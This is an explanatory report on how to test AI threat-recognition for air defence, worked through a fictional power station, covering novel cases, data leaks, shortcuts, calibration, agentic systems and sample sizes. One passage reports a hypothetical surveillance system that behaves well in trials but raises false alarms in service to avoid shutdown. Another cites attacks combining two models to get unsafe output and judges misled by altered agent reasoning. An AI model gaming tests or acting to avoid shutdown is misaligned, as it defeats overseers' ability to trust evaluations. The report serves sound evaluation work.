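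Pairs also allow a stricter score, the share of pairs in which the system engages the threat and holds fire on its twin. A system that engages everything scores 0%. A system that engages a random 95% of tracks scores just under 5% (0.95 × 0.05), although its detection rate is 95%. If the sensors can't detect a difference between the twins, the pair shows their limits and belongs in a separate count.

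*Independent authors.* Hodge and colleagues say that independent testers must check a model before deployment. Independence matters even more when writing the cases, since developers tend to think of surprises they have already prepared for. Those who write the threats should try to beat the system, and people who know civilian traffic, such as air traffic controllers and crop-spraying firms, should help with the benign cases. Somebody else then has to compare the cases with an inventory of the training data, because an outsider can easily reinvent a case that is already in it.

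The developers shouldn't see the test cases or receive detailed results until the test is over. Cases they have seen become training material, and each adjustment they make to the software after looking at results also makes the test set a little more familiar.

A sealed set is also a poor measure of how a system will perform against an enemy who keeps adapting. *Trustworthy Autonomy* (Porter, McAnally and colleagues, 2020) recommends that testers try to measure how quickly an adversary can find a way to exploit the system and how quickly its owners can respond. For the station, that could mean recording how many days a team of attackers takes to design a disguise that works, and how many days the makers then need to fix the weakness.

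The test needs a threshold fixed in advance, because a seller who saw the results first could pick the one that made the system look best. Even if he reported both error rates, he would have chosen the threshold using examples that the system's future users won't have.

Running each case several times shows how stable the system's decision is, since some software gives different answers to the same input and sensor noise varies from one flight to the next. But the Department of Defense's guidebook warns that repeating the same conditions doesn't show how the system copes with others. Ten flights by one new drone are closer to one unseen case than to ten. Sparrow and colleagues add that machines with the same design and training are likely to fail in the same way, so a drone that gets past one system will probably get past the others like it.

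Experts may disagree about whether an unarmed reconnaissance drone or a decoy counts as a threat. The testers have to settle such questions before anyone knows how the system responded, or people will be tempted to excuse its mistakes. Two experts can label each case independently, with a third to settle disagreements, and the testers can report unresolved cases separately.

When threats are rare, even a few labelling errors can badly distort the measured detection rate. Suppose the analysts correctly label all 100 of the station's threats but mistake one in 1,000 of its 100,000 benign tracks for a threat. The test set then has 100 benign tracks labelled as threats, and the system rightly holds fire on nearly all of them. Its measured detection rate falls from 84% to about 42%, though its behaviour hasn't changed.

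### A threat-rich set and a natural stream

No single set of cases can measure everything. A month of ordinary traffic at the power station contains about 8,200 tracks but only eight threats, one or two of them novel, which is too few to estimate the detection rate. A specially built set can contain hundreds of threats, but its harmless cases will be much harder than ordinary traffic.

| What the owner wants to know | Threat-rich test set | Stream at natural rates |
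|---|---|---|
| Detection rate on novel threats | Yes, for the types included | No, too few threats |
| False engagements of look-alikes | Yes | Rarely, too few look-alikes |
| False-engagement rate in ordinary traffic | No, the benign cases are too hard | Yes |
| Alarms per day | No | Yes |
| Precision in the field | No | Only after a long run, and only at that period's base rate |

The owner can take the detection rate from the test set and the false-engagement rate from the stream, then combine them with a range of base rates using Bayes' rule. Confusing the stream's false-engagement rate with the test set's causes large errors. Suppose the system engages 30% of the near-twins in the test set. Applying that rate to the 900 novel benign tracks in a year would give 270 false engagements, when the true number is 45. The 30% is still worth reporting because it indicates what could happen if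 near-twins became common.

The stream doesn't require the system to fire at anything. Porter and colleagues suggest that the armed forces treat risky systems like trainee doctors. Each system would perform its safest tasks under supervision while its software recorded what it would have done with more responsibility. At the station, the software could process live tracks for months with the guns disconnected.

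### Leaks, hidden training data and unseen misses

The simplest way for a held-out test to go wrong is to include near-duplicates of the training data. One drone flight produces hundreds of almost identical readings, so if developers split them at random, the test includes flights the system has already learned. The same happens if two "different" drones have the same airframe and differ only in paint, or if one simulator generated both the training and the test cases. Suppose ten of 20 supposedly novel threats are near-duplicates, and the system detects 95% of those and 40% of the rest. Its measured detection rate is about 68%, although it detects only 40% of the threats that are actually new. To avoid this, testers should keep all data from one flight, airframe or simulator on the same side of the split, then search the training data for the closest match to each test case.

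That search is impossible if nobody can inspect the training data. Many developers now start from a general model that another company trained on a large collection of text or images. They can keep a type of drone out of their own training data, but they can't remove photographs of it that the general model was trained on. The Department of Defense's guidebook also warns that suppliers may refuse to share important data with government testers because it is proprietary.

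The safest test uses things that didn't exist when the model's training ended, such as a newly built airframe, or recordings that have never left a secure archive. If neither is possible, the report should call the cases "not known to be in training", which is a weaker claim than "novel". Testers should also keep sealed cases off the supplier's servers, since a later version of the model might be trained on them.

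Field records have a different weakness, which medical researchers call verification bias. Suppose the power station examines the wreckage of everything it shoots down but checks nothing else. After a year it has verified 228 tracks, of which 84 were threats and 144 were harmless objects. Those records give the correct precision, 37%. But every threat in them is one that the system engaged, so the detection rate calculated from them is 100%. The 16 misses are among the 99,772 tracks that nobody examined. The station will notice a missed drone that explodes, but it may not notice one that takes photographs and flies home.

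Disconnecting the guns doesn't solve this unless analysts check some of the held tracks as well as the alarms. A random check of 1,000 held tracks would probably find no misses, because the expected number is 0.16. It's more efficient to check a larger share of the tracks where misses are likely. The 867 novel tracks on which the system held contain 12 of the 16 misses. If analysts checked a random third of those tracks, they would expect to find four misses and would count each as three. This weighting works with any way of choosing tracks, as long as every held track has a known chance above zero of being chosen.

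### What the Pentagon's guidebook asks for

The Department of Defense published its non-binding guidebook in September 2025, mainly for government teams that test autonomous systems during development. Its section on AI models recommends test data that are independent of the training data and regularly updated as conditions and threats change. It also recommends that test cases include unexpected inputs, sensor failures and adversarial attacks, and that the acceptable range of behaviour be written down before deployment. Because complete testing beforehand is often impossible and many of the worst failures are rare, the guidebook recommends further testing after a system enters service, including attempts by dedicated teams to make it fail.

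All of this is sensible, but the section on AI models doesn't say how different the test data must be from the training data, so a random split of recordings of the same drones could pass as "independent". It also doesn't call for separate error rates on held-out types. The measures it suggests are accuracy, precision, recall (the detection rate), F1 and latency, none of which gives the share of benign cases that the system engages. It refers readers to a companion guidebook for more on testing AI.

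The guidebook's methods for finding surprises mostly deal with new conditions. One of them, automatic domain randomisation, generates many variations of a simulated scene by changing things like the weather, sensor noise, and the size and speed of objects. Testers set the ranges, so this can produce a familiar drone in many kinds of fog, but it is unlikely to produce a design that nobody thought to put in the simulator. The guidebook acknowledges similar limits elsewhere, noting that enemies conceal their plans and capabilities and that testers' assumptions about enemy behaviour may be wrong.

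The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, which the guidebook quotes, partly addresses this by requiring tests of whether a weapon's algorithms "can be rapidly reprogrammed on new input data". Reprogramming helps against a new kind of drone only after its first attack, whereas a held-out test measures how well the weapon handles that first attack.

### A test plan for the power station

The station's owner wants to know whether the system should engage novel tracks by itself. A short plan could look like this:

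1. **Scoring.** Each track counts once. An engagement of a threat counts as a detection only if it leaves the interceptor the 40 seconds it needs. Nobody may exclude a threat because it was hidden or flew in bad weather.
2. **Held-out data.** The makers supply an inventory of their training data. They remove every recording of several attack drones and several harmless aircraft, all recordings from one coastal site, and everything from the past six months.
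3. **New cases.** An outside team builds and flies the threats, covering all four rows of the table of novelty. Civilian pilots and drone operators help design a benign near-twin for each. The report states what the team knew about the system and how long it had to prepare disguises.
4. **Labels.** Two analysts label each case from all the evidence, including its payload, without seeing the system's scores. A third settles disagreements. Unarmed decoys count as benign, and armed or reconnaissance drones count as threats.
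5. **Sealing.** A third party keeps the cases. Before the test, the makers submit the exact software version and threshold in writing, and neither may change until both parts of the test are over.
6. **Threat-rich test.** The testers run each case five times and report how often the decision changes. They count the results by case and by type of aircraft, so that repeats don't pass for extra evidence.
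7. **Natural stream.** The same version processes live traffic for 90 days with the guns disconnected. That should bring about 220 novel benign tracks. Analysts check every alarm, every held track that scored just below the threshold, and a random one in 50 of the rest, then weight the results accordingly.
8. **Results.** The testers report detection and false-engagement rates for each kind of novelty, with raw counts. They also name the type of threat that the system missed most often, because that is the one an enemy would send.
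9. **Replacement.** Once the makers have seen the cases, they may train on them. The next version gets a new sealed set.

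## Why do success rates from training scenarios fail to carry over?

A success rate usually comes from a random sample of the developers' own recordings. If the sample is large enough, the rate will be close to the rate on further cases from the same source. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) calls this a narrow guarantee, because a system in use also encounters cases from other sources.

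The guarantee covers only average performance, as D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) note in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. Novel tracks make up less than 1% of the traffic at the fictional power station, so its software could get every one of them wrong and still get 99% of all tracks right.

There is a mathematical limit on how far accuracy can fall when the source changes, but it rarely helps:

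|accuracy on the old source − accuracy on the new source| ≤ distance between the two sources

One common measure of this distance is total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two sources give to any event. If half of the new source's objects are of kinds the old source never produced, a system that was 95% accurate could fall to 45% and still be within the limit. If all of the objects are of new kinds, its accuracy could fall to zero.

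Hodge and colleagues use the term "closed-world assumption" for the belief that training, test and field cases come from one source. This assumption can fail even in conditions for which its makers declared the system fit. For example, a car's software may not recognise a road sign that appears in only a few training images, or may never have learned a sign that appears in many.

### How the station's scores move

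The station's error rates on familiar and novel tracks follow from a simple model in which each group's scores form a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the software engages any track scoring above 3.09.

| Tracks | Mean score of benign tracks | Mean score of threats | Benign tracks engaged | Threats engaged | Area under the ROC curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 0 | 4.74 | 0.1% | 95% | above 0.999 |
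| Novel | 1.45 | 2.84 | 5% | 40% | 0.84 |

Each rate is the share of a bell curve of scores that lies above the threshold. The average familiar threat scores 1.65 standard deviations above the threshold, so 95% of familiar threats exceed it. The average novel threat scores 0.25 below, so 40% exceed it. The gap between the mean scores of threats and non-threats, d′, is 4.74 for familiar tracks and 1.39 for novel ones. The ROC area is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below d′/√2.

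Novel threats therefore score 1.90 lower than familiar ones, and novel benign tracks score 1.45 higher. A fault that lowers every score by 1.90, such as a weak radar receiver, would cut detection of familiar threats to the same 40%, but it would also cut false engagements almost to zero. Engineers could then restore the original 95% detection rate and 0.1% false-engagement rate by lowering the threshold to about 1.19. In a system without the fault, that threshold would also catch 95% of novel threats, but the system would engage 60% of novel benign tracks. Testers can't tell which problem a system has from a fall in the detection rate alone, so they also need the false-engagement rate.

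The ROC area for all tracks together stays near 0.995 because it averages over every possible pairing of one threat with one benign track.

| Pairing | Share of all pairs | Chance that the threat scores higher |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar threat, familiar benign track | 79.3% | above 0.999 |
| Familiar threat, novel benign track | 0.7% | 0.99 |
| Novel threat, familiar benign track | 19.8% | 0.98 |
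| Novel threat, novel benign track | 0.2% | 0.84 |

If the software could do no better than guess on the pairs in the last row, the pooled area would fall by only 0.0006.

### Shortcuts

A classifier learns to use anything that predicts the right label in its training data, whether or not the connection is real. Researchers call unreliable clues like these shortcuts, or spurious correlations. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* gives the example of a model that has mostly seen cows on grass and camels on sand, and could therefore label any animal on grass a cow.

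If most of the power station's recordings of attack drones came from night raids, the software might give higher scores to anything that flies at night. A new attack drone that arrives by day would then score lower than a familiar one, and a new medical helicopter flying at night would score higher than ordinary benign traffic. Both shifts appear in the station's scores for unfamiliar aircraft.

A test on a random share of the recordings wouldn't reveal this problem, because those recordings would contain the same night raids. The shortcut might even improve the score. D'Amour and colleagues describe a skin cancer classifier that relied heavily on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The marks reflected the doctors' judgement, so using them was the best way to score well on those photographs. But a clinic would want the software to help make that judgement, before anyone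 had marked the lesion.

A classifier that relies on a shortcut can do badly on some cases even when its average accuracy looks good. Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, used Waterbirds, a set of pictures in which the background usually matches the type of bird. After ordinary training, accuracy was only 57.3% on the group of pictures that the classifier handled worst. Kumar then altered each training picture slightly and checked whether the classifier's label changed. It changed far more often for pictures whose background didn't match the bird, because the classifier had in effect memorised them one by one. Rebalancing the training towards those pictures raised accuracy on the worst group to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% when Kumar used labels showing which pictures broke the pattern. The method is useful for a developer who doesn't know what shortcuts the data contain,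 but it can only work if the data include some exceptions.

Training on more exceptions can make a model worse at ordinary cases. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) further trained two models that handle both pictures and text, Llama 3.2 (11 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5-VL (7 billion), on a mixture of ordinary pictures and pictures where a shortcut gives the wrong answer. It then tested them on types of shortcut left out of training. As the share of misleading pictures increased, both models got better at these new types but worse at ordinary pictures. Both models are small by current standards, so the trade-off might be milder in stronger ones. At the power station, a similar change might catch more novel drones but misjudge familiar traffic more often, and familiar traffic makes up 99% of the total.

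### Same training, different system

D'Amour and colleagues argue that removing shortcuts from the data wouldn't be enough, because many different solutions can get the same test score and training produces one of them more or less arbitrarily. They call this underspecification.

To demonstrate it, they trained 50 copies of the image classifier ResNet-50 on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, varying only the random starting state. They also made 30 copies of a larger network already trained on a much bigger collection of pictures. They tested all the copies on ordinary photographs, heavily corrupted versions, and ObjectNet, which shows everyday objects in varied settings and positions.

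| Test | ResNet-50: average accuracy (standard deviation) | Larger network: average accuracy (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The ResNet-50 copies had almost identical accuracy on ordinary photographs, but their accuracy on pixelated ones varied 24 times as much. A copy's score on ordinary photographs did not reliably predict its score on corrupted ones. On ObjectNet, two copies disagreed on half the pictures on average, though their overall accuracies were very close. Two systems with the same error rate can therefore fail on quite different objects.

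The researchers found something similar in software for detecting diabetic eye disease. They made ten copies that differed only in the random start of the last stage of training. Two of the copies had nearly identical calibration on the four types of camera used in training, but clearly different calibration on a fifth type that wasn't. The ten copies' ROC areas also varied more on the fifth type. Only 287 images came from that camera, but the researchers checked whether the small sample could explain the wider spread and concluded that it probably couldn't.

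A test result therefore applies only to the trained copy that was tested. If a supplier retrains the power station's system with the same code and data, its rates on novel tracks may change even if its rates on familiar tracks don't. A buyer could ask for five separately trained copies and test each one on held-out types of drone. If the results differ widely, the training data don't determine how the software should treat such drones, and the delivered copy's score depends heavily on chance.

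### Tuning to the scenarios

Developers try many versions of a system and keep the one that scores best on a set of practice scenarios. That score overstates how well the version will do on new scenarios, because it may have won partly by luck.

The effect is worst for rare cases. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) compared several methods of correcting shortcuts. The researchers chose each method's settings by its average accuracy across groups of pictures, but in most of their datasets the rarest groups had only two examples for tuning. Every method scored well above its final test results during tuning. On datasets with more complicated shortcuts, the tuning scores sometimes led to the wrong settings.

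Suppose the station's developers have recordings of two unusual drones, and each version of the software they try has a 40% chance of detecting each one. A version then has a 16% chance of detecting both. If they try 20 versions and the results are independent, there is a 97% chance that at least one version scores 100%. They would probably choose that version, even though it would still detect only 40% of unusual drones.

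Nobody has to cheat for this to happen, which is one more reason to take the final score from sealed cases.

### Confidence that doesn't fall

An unfamiliar case would be less dangerous if the system's confidence dropped whenever its accuracy did. It often doesn't.

In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson of the US Air Force described a test of an experimental program for recognising missiles. According to *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, the program began with readings from a sensor that viewed its target from a slant and had only one surface-to-surface missile to find. It then received data from a different sensor that looked for several missiles from almost directly overhead. Simpson said it was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time" with the second sensor. The 90% in the title is the program's confidence in its answers, not its accuracy with the first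 sensor, for which the article gives no figure.

This is an anecdote from an official, with no count of test cases and no breakdown into missed missiles and false detections. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, so his account doesn't show which change caused the failure. But it's a good example of how an ordinary change in viewing conditions can make a system give wrong answers with high confidence. Simpson blamed the training data. According to the article, the usual remedy of collecting more data is harder for an air force than for a car maker, because pictures of Chinese or Russian missiles from every angle are hard to get.

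The station's scores show how such a gap can arise. Among familiar tracks, a threat is about 11,000 times as likely as a benign object to score exactly 4.34. Before scoring, the odds against a familiar track being a threat are about 1,240 to 1, so a score of 4.34 raises the odds that it is a threat to 9 to 1, or 90%. Among novel tracks, a threat is only 21 times as likely as a benign object to get that score, and the odds against a threat before scoring are 45 to 1, so the true probability is 32%. Software calibrated on familiar tracks would report 90% in both cases.

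Field recordings may not reveal the problem, because owners usually have plenty of them but no labels. Some algorithms try to estimate a model's accuracy without labels, for example from its confidence or from how often several models agree. *ODP-Bench* (2025) compares these algorithms and finds that they fail on datasets with strong shortcuts. When the researchers tested five of them on groups of pictures without strong shortcuts, the failure disappeared, and average rank correlations between predicted and actual accuracy were 0.64 to 0.79. The estimates are therefore least reliable where an owner most needs them. If a shortcut is wrong, several models that learned it may all agree on the wrong answer.

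### Opponents and clues that a test is a test

Battlefield conditions change even when no one is trying to fool the software. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* quotes Arthur Holland Michel, a researcher at a United Nations disarmament institute, who argues that battlefield data will always vary more than the limited sample used to build and check a system. Colijn and Podar give the example of armies changing uniforms during a long war, which makes combatants harder for software to recognise. They add that the legal definitions behind the labels can change.

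An enemy makes the gap between training and real success rates much wider by looking for the system's weaknesses. Suppose the testers try five new types of attack drone at the power station, and the software detects 70%, 60%, 40%, 20% and 10% of them. The average is 40%, which would be a fair forecast if the enemy picked types at random. But the enemy can see which drones come back or hit their targets. After a few raids it will send mostly the fifth type, and the detection rate will fall towards 10% even if the software and the weather stay the same. The rate could fall further if the enemy can design a sixth type that is even harder to detect.

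A test can also contain clues that are missing in real use. If every hostile drone in a trial carries a GPS transponder so testers can follow it, software trained on similar trials may learn to recognise the transponder. Testers can check for this shortcut by switching off some transponders or moving them to the harmless aircraft.

A more capable model could in principle recognise a test and change its behaviour. Colijn and Podar warn about this but offer no measurements. They imagine a surveillance system that performs perfectly in trials but raises false alarms in service so that nobody shuts it down for finding too little. A radar classifier that only turns readings into scores has little scope to do this. The concern is more serious for systems built on large language models, which can read their instructions and work out what situation they are in. Testers can reduce the risk for either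 sort of system by inserting test cases into live traffic while the guns are disconnected, and comparing the results with those from an obvious test.

### When better scores do carry over

Strong evidence shows that models that do well on familiar cases often do well on unfamiliar ones. Miller and colleagues trained more than 3,000 models, from simple statistical methods to large neural networks, and plotted each model's accuracy on familiar data against its accuracy on shifted data. Instead of raw percentages, they used z, the measure used to calculate d′. In many cases the points fell almost exactly on a straight line.

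One of their examples uses a test set that Recht and colleagues built in 2019 by following ImageNet's original collection method as closely as they could. Small differences in collection changed the models' accuracies substantially, but the models stayed in almost the same order. Across 219 models, a straight-line fit between accuracy on the original test set and accuracy on the new one had an R² of 0.996, where 1 is perfect. In another example, the researchers trained 162 models on satellite images from 2002 to 2013 and tested them on images from 2016 to 2018, counting only the region of the world where each model did worst. The R² was 0.984.

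The lines show that a model with a better score on familiar data will usually have a better score on shifted data too, not that its two scores will be the same. Suppose detection rates at the power station followed such a line with a slope of 1. Improving detection of familiar threats from 95% to 99% would then raise detection of novel ones from 40% to about 67%. That would be a big improvement and a good reason for developers to keep working on ordinary accuracy, but a buyer who expected 99% on novel threats would still be badly wrong.

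This is consistent with the findings of D'Amour and colleagues. Their copies all had nearly the same accuracy on familiar photographs, so a trend across very different models doesn't show which copy will do better on unfamiliar ones.

Training on broad collections of data before specialising can also help. In D'Amour and colleagues' results, the larger network correctly identified about 52% of ObjectNet pictures, twice ResNet-50's share, and was nearly three times as accurate on pixelated pictures, though its size may explain part of the gain. Miller and colleagues found mixed effects. On satellite images, models with broad pre-training followed the same line as the others, so they improved on shifted data only in line with their improvement on familiar data. On photographs from wildlife cameras in new places, pre-trained models followed a different line and fit it much more closely, with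 an R² of 0.88 compared with 0.54 for the others.

The pattern also has exceptions. Miller and colleagues tested models that look for breast cancer in tissue samples from several hospitals. Models that were 95% accurate at the familiar hospitals were anywhere from about 50% (chance) to 95% accurate at a new one, whose laboratory stained and photographed samples differently. Pre-training didn't make accuracy at the new hospital any easier to predict. Training on heavily altered images only narrowed the range.

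Later studies suggest that such exceptions are more common than the straight lines imply. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, argue that a line can appear because researchers pool many different kinds of shifted case. According to *Why its critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine learning metrics*, from MIT's Laboratory for Information and Decision Systems, the team trained thousands of models on data from one setting, tried them in another, and searched for groups of cases that the most accurate models got wrong. In these groups, higher accuracy on familiar cases no longer reliably meant higher accuracy on shifted ones.

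Anyone who searches for groups of cases that good models get wrong will find some, so finding them is weak evidence by itself. The researchers' partial answer is that they set aside cases that were simply hard to classify, and the groups they found had something recognisable in common. For a guard system, such a group could be one new type of drone, and an enemy could send only that type.

*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* makes the broader criticism that popular benchmarks show straight lines because they leave out the harmful kind of change, in which a shortcut stops working or reverses. If that's right, the lines are real but come from tests that were too easy. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, show that the relationship can even reverse, so that models that score better on familiar data do worse on shifted data.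 Mislabelled training data combined with irrelevant features can be enough to cause this. Military data may well have both, since analysts often have to guess what a distant object was.

A buyer with ten bids can reasonably use scores on familiar drones to rule out weak systems, because a system that can't recognise known drones is unlikely to do well on new ones, but shouldn't use those scores to choose between the finalists.

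### Systems that change after the test

With agentic AI, the system itself can change between the test and the field, as well as the cases it faces. Agentic systems pursue a goal by choosing their own steps, using tools and remembering earlier work. In June 2026 the US Department of War launched Agent Network, in which AI agents will continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and offer options to commanders. The department promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight".

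Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, ask whether current testing methods can support promises about how a system will perform in use. A case for fielding a system needs claims about what it will do, evidence from tests, and an argument that the evidence supports the claims in real use. They think the trouble with agentic systems lies in that argument. They collected 240 testing practices from 26 documents, mostly American, British and NATO, and identified eight assumptions behind them.

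| What testers assume | Why an agentic system strains the assumption |
|---|---|
| Its behaviour falls into types, so one test can stand for many cases | It can combine its tools into actions that nobody listed, and the path it takes can matter as much as the result |
| Testers can specify the inputs in advance | It decides which sources to consult while it is running |
| Its connections to other systems are settled before use | It can gain new tools, databases and helper agents later |
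| Repeated trials are independent samples of stable behaviour | Each step affects the next, so small differences can grow |
| Test evidence stays valid until somebody declares a change | Its memory can change its behaviour while the version number stays the same |
| Its objective stays fixed | It can reorder its priorities as the situation changes |
| Parts that passed their own tests will behave the same way together | Agents pass each other messages that they compose as they work |
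| A person can supervise it | It may be too opaque, too fast or too changeable for anyone to follow |

Suppose the power station bought an agent that could look up flight plans, keep records of earlier raids and send work to other agents. In one test, it might check the flight plans and correctly hold fire on a crop-sprayer. A month later, it might retrieve a record of an earlier crop-sprayer that carried explosives and fire without checking the flight plans. The usual procedure would not require a new test, because nobody would have updated the software.

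Richard and colleagues inferred most of these strains from the properties of agents and didn't test them. They also relied on public documents, so classified programmes may already have solved some of the problems. Their analysis excludes conventional machine learning, and the eight assumptions are much safer to make about a fixed radar classifier than about an agent.

The claim that parts behave differently together has some experimental support. Richard and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which an attacker got unsafe output 43% of the time by combining two models, each of which complied less than 3% of the time when attacked alone. This shows that testing the parts separately isn't enough to certify the whole system, but because the attacker chose the combination deliberately, the 43% figure doesn't estimate how often ordinary teams of agents would fail.

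The paper concludes that testers can't currently support a broad claim such as "this system is safe to use", but may be able to support narrower ones if the methods mature:

- **A limited mission.** The owner trusts the system only in a stated role and under stated conditions. At the station, it might advise on tracks over the sea but not on those near the airport. Makers of self-driving cars already work this way, but roads are easier to describe in advance than a battlefield, where an enemy is trying to upset the description.
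- **Correct steps as well as correct answers.** An agent that holds fire on an airliner after reading the wrong flight plan has the right answer for a bad reason. Testers can use another AI model to review the steps, but such judges need testing too. In one study the paper cites, changing an agent's written reasoning while leaving its actions alone raised the judge's false-positive rate by up to 90%.
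- **Rules that software enforces.** A separate program checks each serious action before it happens, and could block any order to fire into an airline corridor. This works for precise rules but not for a vague goal such as "protect the station".
- **A known amount of variation.** Testers repeat the same task with the same version, tools and starting memory, then report how much the behaviour varies. Without that figure, nobody can tell a real change from noise. The paper cites a finding that seven of ten recent designs for coordinating agents reported effects smaller than the variation between runs.

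These claims also need an expiry date. Richard and colleagues want the decision to field a system to be revisited throughout its service life, with a named owner for any remaining uncertainty. One method they discuss is to keep a frozen copy of the system from when it passed, replay a sample of live inputs to it, and compare its decisions with those of the working system. At the power station, the copy would have no record of the armed crop-sprayer, so the two would disagree about the next one. The comparison wouldn't show which was right, and Richard and colleagues say nobody has yet established how much disagreement should trigger a new test.

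## How many unseen cases does a test need?

A system that never changes can still score differently from one test to the next, because its measured error rates depend partly on which cases come up. The system at the fictional power station engaged 8 of the year's 20 novel threats, or 40%. With another 20 threats of the same sort, it might easily have engaged 6 or 11. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range, calculated by a method that captures the true rate in about 95% of repeated tests. For 8 out of 20, the range is roughly 22% to 61%.

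### The range around a measured rate

The simplest interval starts from the standard error, which is the typical gap between a measured rate p and the true one:

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

For 8 out of 20 this is √(0.4 × 0.6 / 20), or 11 percentage points. Going 1.96 standard errors either side of 40% gives 19% to 61%. The formula works badly for small tests and extreme rates. If a system makes no errors at all, the interval has no width, as if five clean cases could prove it perfect. The Wilson interval, which dates from 1927, avoids this and gives the 22% to 61% above. Here it is for all four of the station's rates:

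| Kind of track | Engaged | Measured rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar threats | 76 of 80 | 95% | 88% to 98% |
| Novel threats | 8 of 20 | 40% | 22% to 61% |
| Familiar benign tracks | 99 of 99,000 | 0.1% | 0.08% to 0.12% |
| Novel benign tracks | 45 of 900 | 5% | 3.8% to 6.6% |

The uncertainty about novel threats is large enough to affect decisions. At the measured rates, engaging novel alarms makes sense if a miss is more than 5.6 times as bad as a false engagement. That threshold falls to 3.7 if the true detection rate is 61% and rises to about 10 if it is 22%. A commander who considers a miss 7 times as bad as a false engagement can't tell from a test with 20 threats whether to engage.

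Halving the width of a confidence interval takes about four times as many cases. To estimate a rate near 40% to within ten percentage points either way, testers need about 92 independent threats. To get within five points, they need about 370.

Comparing two systems is also hard with so few cases. Suppose a rival catches 11 of the same 20 threats. The gap is 15 points, but its standard error is 16 points if the testers treat the two results as unrelated. Evan Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), a guide from the AI company Anthropic to the statistics of testing language models, recommends comparing systems case by case, since the same cases tend to be hard for both. If the two systems' results have a correlation of 0.5 across cases, this method lowers the standard error to 11 points without requiring more cases, but the rival's lead could still easily be luck.

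### A test with no errors

Suppose a system holds on all n benign cases in a test. If its true false-engagement rate is f and the cases are independent, it had a (1 − f)ⁿ chance of doing so. The 95% upper bound is the value of f that makes this chance 5%:

1. (1 − f)ⁿ = 0.05
2. n × ln(1 − f) = ln 0.05, which is about −3
3. When f is small, ln(1 − f) is close to −f, so f is about 3/n

This is the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) urged surgeons to remember it when they read of an operation with no complications. They gave the rule for samples of more than 30. It also works for missed threats, and the exact version of step 1 covers smaller tests.

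| What the owner wants to show, with 95% confidence | Smallest test, if the system makes no errors |
|---|---|
| It misses fewer than 1 threat in 10 | 29 threats |
| It misses fewer than 1 threat in 20 | 59 threats |
| It engages fewer than 1% of benign cases | 299 benign cases |
| It engages fewer than 0.1% of benign cases | about 3,000 benign cases |

A single false engagement raises the number of benign cases needed from 3,000 to about 4,700. Tests that allow no errors also fail many good systems. A system whose actual false-engagement rate is 0.05%, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of completing 3,000 benign cases without an error. To have a good chance of passing, a seller needs either a system far better than the requirement or a much longer test that allows some errors.

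A record with no false positives can leave precision almost completely unknown when threats are very rare. *The First Positive* discusses a medical test that had produced no false positives in 13,000 people, for a condition that affects one person in 250,000. If the true false-positive rate is zero, every positive result is right. If it is one in 13,000, only 4.9% of positives are right, even if the test catches every real case. The rule of three allows a rate three times as high, which would cut precision to 1.7%.

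### Twenty flights by four drones

All these figures assume that the cases are independent. Suppose the 20 novel threats in a test are five flights by each of four new drones. If the software misses one drone's first flight because of the drone's odd wing shape, it will probably miss that drone's other four flights too.

Statisticians measure the similarity within a group by the intra-cluster correlation, ρ. It is 0 if two flights by the same drone are no more alike than flights by different drones, and 1 if the software always treats every flight by a given drone in the same way. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* gives the standard correction, called the design effect, for groups of m cases each:

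design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

The effective sample size is the number of cases divided by the design effect. If ρ is 0.5, five flights per drone give a design effect of 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3, so 20 flights give as much information as 20/3, or about 6.7, independent flights. The interval around a detection rate of 40% widens to roughly 14% to 74%.

Flying the same four drone types more often barely helps. With 100 flights each, the design effect is 50.5, so the 400 flights are equivalent to 7.9 independent ones. However many flights the testers add, the effective sample size cannot exceed eight, the number of types divided by ρ. Flying twenty types once each would give an effective sample size of 20.

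The correlation in classrooms or clinics is usually below 0.2, according to the same paper, but it could be much higher for drones. If the software has a 5% detection rate for half of all new types and a 75% rate for the other half, ρ is about 0.5. For the five types in the earlier example, with detection rates from 10% to 70%, ρ is about 0.2.

The size of this effect varies between datasets. Evan Miller found that allowing for shared passages tripled the standard error of Anthropic models' scores on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage. That is equivalent to losing almost nine-tenths of the questions. On RACE-H, another reading test, the correction added only 10%. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) gives an example in which 600 rows of data, 20 from each subject, carry about as much information as 48 independent rows when ρ is 0.6. It recommends treating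 the number of groups as the main measure of sample size for any claim about new groups, because ρ is rarely known precisely.

Software packages can correct standard errors for grouping, but the corrected errors are still too small when there are few groups. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of the cultural values in language models, cites a rule of thumb that about 50 groups are needed, and says that with 11 to 20 groups, a significance test meant to have a 5% false positive rate has a rate of 8% to 12%. A test with four drones is well below both figures, so the testers should report the result for each drone separately.

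Repeating each case has a similar limit. The station's test plan runs every case five times, which averages out randomness in the software's decisions but not chance differences in which cases the testers chose. In one of Evan Miller's examples, where questions range evenly in difficulty from impossible to trivial, five runs cut the variance of the score by 53%, and no number of runs could cut it by more than two-thirds.

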